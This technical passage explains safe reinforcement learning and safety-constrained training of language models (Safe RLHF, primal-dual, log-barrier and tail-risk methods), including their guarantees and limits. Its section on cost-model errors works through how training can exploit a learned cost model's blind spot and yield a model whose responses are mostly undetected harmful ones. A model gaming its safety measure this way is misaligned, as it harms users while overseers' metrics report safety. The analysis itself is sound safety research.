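Mestres and colleagues compared their methods with CPO on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In the first, a robot moved to a target around unknown obstacles. Both versions of safe gradient flow outperformed CPO, and their average cost either stayed within the limit throughout training or returned within it after an unsafe start. In the second, a cart had to balance a pole without hitting a wall. All methods stayed safe on average, but safe gradient flow earned more reward than CPO.

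These results don't test the episode formula. The robot's policy had 800 parameters, so with δ = 0.005 the gradient condition requires more than 20,000 episodes per update even if E is as large as ψ, but training collected 100. The theorem also assumes unbiased estimates, and the fastest version biased them by clipping the probability ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses part of this gap by allowing biased estimates like those in PPO. Violations can still occur, but their size is limited to the bias of the cost estimate, plus a sampling error ε and a term that grows with the square of the gradient error. In the two-step example with unbiased estimates, estimating the cost with a sampling error of 0.01 takes about 77,000 episodes per update, wherever the policy is. A developer can tighten the threshold to cancel the remaining violation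 only if they know the bias.

The extension also covers limits on the probability that an episode contains any collision. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can't express this exactly, because an average of 0.1 per episode could mean one unsafe step in 10% of episodes or ten in 1%. Policies trained with the extension in simulation controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid and flew a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions. According to the paper, the implementation doesn't meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

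### Starting at p = 0.95 and starting at p = 0

In the two-step example, if training starts at p = 0.95 and uses exact values, every policy along the way has a cost of at most 0.2, and training ends at or near p = 0.890, the best feasible policy. It never comes near the trap at p = 0, because it would have to pass through unsafe policies to get there.

From p = 0, a log barrier can't even begin, since the margin is −0.2 and a negative number has no real logarithm. Putting the negative margin into the gradient formula anyway would turn the barrier around and reward larger violations. Safe gradient flow has to satisfy

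0.2α + 1.2ξ + (β/2)ξ² ≤ 0

Any ξ that does so is negative, and p can't go below 0. With α = 1 and β = 4, there is no solution. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* then uses a step that only reduces cost, but that step also points below zero, so the policy stays where it is.

A slightly unsafe start is less serious. From p = 0.88, the violation falls from 0.017 to 0.008 in one update and continues to shrink. If the initial violation is larger, the outcome depends on which side of the cost peak the policy starts on, as with CPO's recovery steps.

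### Where a safe starting policy comes from

Something outside the training run has to establish that the first policy is safe. For a robot, standing still or following a hand-written rule may be enough. For language models, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model that has already learned from example answers and meets every threshold with some margin. A first policy can also come from a simulator, but its margin may be smaller on the real machine.

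Starting with an extremely cautious policy can slow training. If p is a sigmoid of θ, the chain rule multiplies the gradient with respect to p by p(1 − p), which is about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so training makes little progress at first. Starting at a value such as p = 0.95 leaves both a margin and a usable gradient.

If a candidate policy's safety is unknown, someone has to run it to find out, which can cause the harm that safe exploration is meant to prevent. Testing in a simulator avoids this. On a real machine, a person or a separate safety system has to be ready to intervene.

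### Checking a finished policy by sampling

A developer who needs only a safe final policy can measure its cost directly. Suppose every episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, and let Ĉ be the average cost over N independent episodes. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(J_C ≥ Ĉ + t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

For a margin t of 0.05 and an error probability of 0.01, this gives

N = ln(100)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 921

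The developer accepts the policy if its average cost over 921 episodes is at most d − 0.05. A policy whose true cost exceeds d then has at most about a 1% chance of being accepted.

This number depends heavily on the margin t, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 23,000 episodes. It doesn't depend on the size of the network or the length of an episode, and the check works even if training hasn't converged. In the two-step example, the policy p = 0.95 passes the 921-episode check almost every time. The policy p = 0.90 is also safe, with a cost of 0.184, but it passes only about 0.4% of the time because its average cost over those episodes has to be below 0.15.

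The check assumes that the test episodes come from the same environment and starting conditions as later use, so a test in a simulator certifies the policy only for that simulator. It also assumes a fixed policy, so any further training requires a new test. If the developer tests many candidates and keeps one that passes, each test needs a smaller error probability. With 100 candidates and a total error probability of 1%, each test needs about 1,840 episodes.

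The check limits the average cost, which a rare disaster hardly changes. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 40% chance of never appearing in 921 episodes. It also adds at most 0.001 to the expected cost, far less than the margin of 0.05. Giving the disaster a much higher cost doesn't solve this, because the inequality requires a bounded cost range, and the number of episodes needed grows with the square of that range.

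Counting the harm separately is more direct. If 921 episodes pass without the harm, the developer can conclude with 99% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about one in 200 episodes. Showing at the same confidence that it occurs in fewer than one in a million takes about 4.6 million episodes without it.

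## Safety-constrained training of language models

Like the sampling check, constrained training of language models usually limits the average of a cost function. This function is harder to define than a count of falls because it has to measure how harmful a piece of text is. That measurement usually comes from another neural network.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label each response safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. They used these data to train a reward model r and a cost model c, which assigns positive costs to harmful responses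 and negative costs to harmless ones.

In CMDP terms, the prompt x is the state and the whole response y is a single action. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

The limit τ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO updated the model, and the multiplier followed the rule

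ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − τ)

This rule raises λ much faster than RCPO's does. At p = 0 in the two-step example, with the first-round settings of λ = 1 and α = 0.01, λ would exceed any bound after about 500 updates. The method also divides the policy loss by 1 + λ, so as λ grows, the policy update would become plain descent on cost, which doesn't move the policy away from p = 0.

After three rounds of training with the multiplier, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell to 2.45%, from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. None of seven fixed penalty weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did. But Dai and colleagues proved no convergence rate, and theorems for this kind of training came later.

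### Concave over distributions, nonconcave in the weights

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The constrained problem is then

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Suppose the developer could choose the probability of every response to every prompt directly. Expected reward and cost are linear in these probabilities, and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them. The problem is therefore concave, and under the Slater condition the duality gap is zero. For each λ, the Lagrangian has a single maximiser, which reweights the reference model:

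π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[(r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β]

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the slope of the dual function is the cost limit τ minus the expected cost of π_λ. If the best multiplier is positive, the slope there is zero, so the expected cost of π_λ equals the limit. The KL penalty thus removes the ties between safe and unsafe policies that can occur with an unregularised Lagrangian.

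A network's weights don't control each probability separately, so the concavity doesn't carry over to the weights. The two-step example shows this when each pair of actions is treated as one response. Suppose the reference model takes action 1 with probability 0.95 at each step, and β = 0.1. Training starts from the reference model with λ = 0, and the policy settles before each increase in λ.

| λ | Cost, all distributions | Cost, shared p |
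|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.408 |
| 1.03 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.400 |

If the policy can choose any distribution, raising the multiplier λ brings the cost down to the limit of 0.2. With shared p, the policy has already moved to p = 0.11 by the time λ starts rising, and every later increase in λ pushes it towards p = 0. A stronger KL penalty, with β of at least 0.59, would prevent this by keeping the policy close enough to the reference model to be safe even at λ = 0, but the policy's reward would then be at most 0.110.

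Chittepu and colleagues keep the reference model's weights frozen. Their method samples several responses from the model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. They estimate λ by a one-dimensional search on a small set of prompts. With Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values violated the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

They also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 2, reducing just one term of the bound to 0.1 requires about 670 billion sampled responses per prompt. Even an exact λ wouldn't guarantee that the limit is met, because picking the best of a few samples only approximates π_λ.

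### Convergence on average from human judgements

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, April 2026) presents two algorithms that use people's comparisons of conversations and their judgments of whether single conversations are harmless, without learning reward or cost models. A known formula, the link function, relates the probability of each comparison result or judgment to the underlying reward or harmlessness.

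The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, the Slater condition and a table with separate probabilities for every state. For the first algorithm, the average reward gap and the violation of the averaged constraint are, in expectation, at most a constant times

1/√T + L√(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ)

Here T is the number of updates, M the number of people who answer each question, and H the length of the sampled conversations. L measures how much the link function magnifies errors in the answers. The violation is a signed average over the run, and the theorem doesn't cover the final policy.

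Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual link function in RLHF, L is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9. Getting the second term down to 0.1 would then take over a trillion people per question. In practice, far fewer would probably be enough, since in a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, 64 simulated evaluators did about as well as 256.

Unlike the simulation, a language model doesn't fit the tabular setting. The first algorithm samples conversations from every state at every update, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The second algorithm avoids this by comparing the policy with a slightly altered copy. Its bound has a leading term of n/T^(1/4), where n is the number of state-action pairs and T is the number of updates. Even with the simulation's 40 pairs, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 26 billion updates. Liu and colleagues leave neural policies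 and realistic language-model tasks to future work.

### A last-iterate theorem and a counterexample

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) aim to guarantee that the last iterate converges. Their method predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses these predictions to make the actual update. This damps the oscillation between the policy and the multipliers.

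Theorem 3.4 covers optimisation over all response distributions. It assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and costs, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, plus the squared error in the multipliers, shrinks by a constant factor per update. The KL divergence also bounds how much the current policy can violate the constraint. If the constrained score lies between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.005 means the violation is at most 0.1.

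Corollary 3.10 extends the result to policies with parameters, such as neural networks. It requires a strictly feasible policy within the class, log-probabilities that change at a limited rate with the parameters, and a limit on the error of each update. The last iterate then reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose radius depends on the update error and p_min. For language models p_min is tiny, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

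The corollary also seems to need a condition that rules out infeasible local minima. The two-step example with shared p is a counterexample when p is a sigmoid of θ, θ stays between −5 and 5, the reference model has p = 0.05, β = 0.1, and updates are exact. All the listed assumptions hold, and p = 0.99 is strictly feasible, but training starts on the unsafe side of the cost peak and moves towards θ = −5. With the suggested step sizes, λ then rises by about 0.07 per update forever. Its error eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so no finite radius can make the corollary true here.

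Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their method met the safety constraint, while standard primal-dual training ended with worse safety. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that their method is more stable, but doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned baseline. Their implementation used PPO updates and applied the prediction only to the multiplier, so the corollary doesn't cover the trained model.

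### Safe exploration with eight parameters

The November paper by Chen and colleagues, whose log-barrier method learns from human judgements, has the strongest safety guarantee of the three. Theorem 4.2 makes the same assumptions as Ni and Kamgarpour's safety proof, including a known safe start and the extended MFCQ, and also assumes a known link function. If training makes T updates and the estimates for each update have probability δ of being inaccurate, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − Tδ that every policy in training stays strictly feasible, including the altered copies used to estimate gradients.

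Theorem 4.3 adds near-optimal reward, up to a policy-class error, under a form of Fisher non-degeneracy that ignores zero eigenvalues.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with Liu and colleagues' second algorithm on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They froze the model's original weights and trained eight added parameters.

| Test | Unsafe iterates, primal-dual | Worst margin, primal-dual | Unsafe iterates, log barrier | Worst margin, log barrier |
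|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CMDP, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | above 0 |
| Small CMDP, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | above 0 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | 0.025 |

The log barrier raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the primal-dual method raised it to 2.94. Safety during training therefore reduced the gain in helpfulness, but most of the gain remained.

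These runs must have used narrower error allowances than the theorem's, so they don't test the theorem's allowances. In the small CMDP, the method estimated each margin from at most 2,048 conversations per update. With Bradley-Terry evaluators, the theorem's allowance for error in a margin would then be at least 42 at any confidence level, but no margin can exceed 3.7. The method subtracts the allowance from the estimated margin, so with an allowance this large it couldn't have certified any policy as safe.

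Nobody has checked whether the extended MFCQ holds for the language model. With eight parameters, the model can't represent most policies, so the policy-class error in the reward guarantee could be large. The human judgements were simulated from the Safe RLHF reward and cost models.

### What a limit on average cost permits

Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the other 10%. The average is

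0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4

The model meets a limit of 0 even though one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer, because very safe answers to ordinary questions offset harmful answers to dangerous ones.

Lowering the limit on average cost doesn't necessarily reduce harmful responses. If the safe responses scored −4 instead of −1, the average would be −3.1, which meets the stricter limit of −3 with just as many harmful responses. Training can lower the average by making safe responses score lower, without changing any harmful ones. A limit on the average restricts the share of harmful responses only if costs have a known lower bound. If no response scores below −1 and every harmful one scores at least 5, an average of 0 allows up to one harmful response in six.

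### Per-prompt and probabilistic limits

A per-prompt constraint requires the expected cost to be at most τ for every prompt, so good answers to one prompt can't offset bad answers to another. If the policy can be any response distribution, the problem splits into a separate concave problem for each prompt, each with its own multiplier. Strong duality holds for a prompt if the reference model can give at least one response with a cost below τ, such as a refusal. A network would also have to satisfy the constraint on prompts it never saw in training. The three 2026 theorems don't cover per-prompt constraints.

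The original constraint in Safe RLHF was stricter and allowed no harmful responses. Its exact solution removes every response with positive cost from the reference model's distribution and reweights the rest by reward. A softmax can't do this because it gives every response positive probability. A separate filter can block responses after the model generates them, and Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after generation.

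A probabilistic constraint limits how often harm occurs. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it has at least a 1 − δ probability of keeping every state in an episode safe. They show that an ordinary expected-cost constraint can enforce this. If an episode has N steps and the expected fraction of unsafe steps is at most δ/N, the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ. For a 20-turn conversation and δ = 0.01, this constraint allows at most 0.05% of turns to be unsafe on average.

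This substitute can be too strict because it counts every unsafe turn. If the policy class can represent every policy, the loss in reward is at most λ*δ(N − 1)/N, where λ* is the optimal multiplier of the substitute problem. The same expression bounds the duality gap of the probabilistic problem. For a single response, N is 1, so the loss and the gap are both zero. In that case, setting the cost to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise turns the limit on average cost into a limit on the probability of harm, and the problem stays concave over distributions.

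In the example above, the model would fail a 1% limit, since 10% of its responses are harmful. But a probabilistic limit doesn't account for severity, so an insult and instructions for a weapon count the same unless the developer sets separate limits. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain also analyse a primal-dual algorithm, but they prove feasibility only on average.

### Tail-risk limits

Tail-risk constraints take severity into account. One common measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst cases. For the worst 10% in the example it is 5, so a limit of 0 would reject the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use a more general constraint. They sort the costs of the trained model and the reference model from lowest to highest and compare them at each quantile q:

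∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q gives the cost at each quantile, and the weights w(q) determine how much each part of the distribution counts. The left side adds up the improvements over the reference model. Corollary 3 shows that if the constraint holds and no quantile gets worse, the weighted average of costs falls by at least κ. Putting all the weight on the worst cases gives a guarantee for CVaR.

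The condition that no quantile gets worse is essential, but the constraint doesn't enforce it. Suppose training changes the costs in the example from −1 and +5 to −13 and +50. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the cost of the harmful tenth of responses rises tenfold. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, this change would violate the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues expect such deterioration to fade as training converges, but they don't prove it.

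The constraint also removes the convexity of the expected-cost problem. With equal weights, the left side is a convex function of the response distribution, and putting a lower bound on a convex function generally gives a nonconvex feasible set. Strong duality may then fail even when optimizing over all response distributions. The paper's theorem about training derives a gradient estimator but doesn't establish convergence.

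In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model judged 93% of responses safe under ordinary Safe RLHF with an average limit of −10, 97% with CVaR weights, and 92% with equal weights. GPT-4o-mini also compared the weighted versions' responses with those of Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a small difference given that its win rate varied by several points between seeds. A version with exponentially rising weights had a larger margin, winning 28.0% and losing 19.9%. Extra weight on the worst cases seems to help, but the evidence comes from three seeds and one small model.

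### High-confidence tests

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training. The method checks each candidate model on held-out data and releases it only if it meets the constraint with high probability. Like the sampling check for robots, the test doesn't depend on convergence. In the paper's evaluations, the method improved helpfulness and harmlessness compared with Safe RLHF.

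The test makes the result more certain but doesn't change what the constraint measures. The constraint limits expected cost, so the model with an average of −0.4 would pass with enough data. If the cost model's scores lie between −20 and 20, then by Hoeffding's inequality, confirming an average with a margin of 1 and a 1% error probability takes about 3,700 independent prompts.

### Errors in the cost model

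Any guarantee that uses a learned cost model applies only to the scores that model assigns. In Safe RLHF, the cost models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Human labels are uncertain too, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

Test accuracy can be misleading because training changes which responses the model gives. Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt:

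| Response | Probability | Reward | Learned cost | Actually harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 0 | −1 | no |
| Harmful, detected | 49% | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Harmful, missed | 1% | 1 | −1 | yes |

The cost model is right on 99% of the reference model's responses. If the limit on average cost is −0.9 and β = 0.1, the exact solution to the constrained problem is a model that gives the missed harmful response 94.8% of the time and the detected one 5%. This model meets the limit, but 99.8% of its responses are harmful, compared with 50% before training. The multiplier can't correct this, because the refusal and the missed response have the same learned cost.

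A stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to the data on which the cost model was accurate. With β = 1, the missed response has a probability of only 4.9%, and about 10% of all responses are harmful. People can also red-team the model, searching for prompts and responses that expose failures, and add the missed harms they find to the training data. Dai and colleagues did this before their second and third rounds.

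Liu and colleagues propose asking people directly, which removes the learned cost model but leaves the measurement problem. Their theorems and those of Chen and colleagues assume that answers follow the known link function. If evaluators consistently overlook some kind of harm, the estimated margin will be too large, and collecting more answers from the same evaluators won't correct it.

Results can also depend on which model judges the responses. In the experiments on choosing among sampled responses, Chittepu and colleagues found that a larger λ clearly reduced harm as measured by a separate cost model from the Safe RLHF project, but made little difference as measured by GPT-4o-mini. They argue that GPT-4o-mini's ratings mix helpfulness with harmlessness, since the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the measured improvement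 could also be partly specific to cost models trained on similar data. Human ratings of the same responses would help settle this.

### When the prompts change

The expected cost is also an average over prompts, so it can change even if the model and the cost model stay the same. In the example with costs of −1 and +5, the average rises above 0 once more than one sixth of the prompts are dangerous, and at 20% it is 0.2. A user who sends only dangerous prompts gets an average cost of 5.

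A cost limit with a safety margin can allow for moderate changes in the prompts. If costs span a range of B and a fraction s of the prompts changes, the average cost rises by at most sB. With a range of 6, a developer who expects up to 10% of prompts to change would need a margin of 0.6. The margin doesn't help against attackers, who can choose every prompt they send.

Changes in how often each prompt occurs don't affect a per-prompt constraint, but a finite training set can't establish that the constraint holds for new prompts. The high-confidence test has the same limitation. Safe RLHF covered only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, each response influences the next prompt, so a change to the model can change the prompts it receives.
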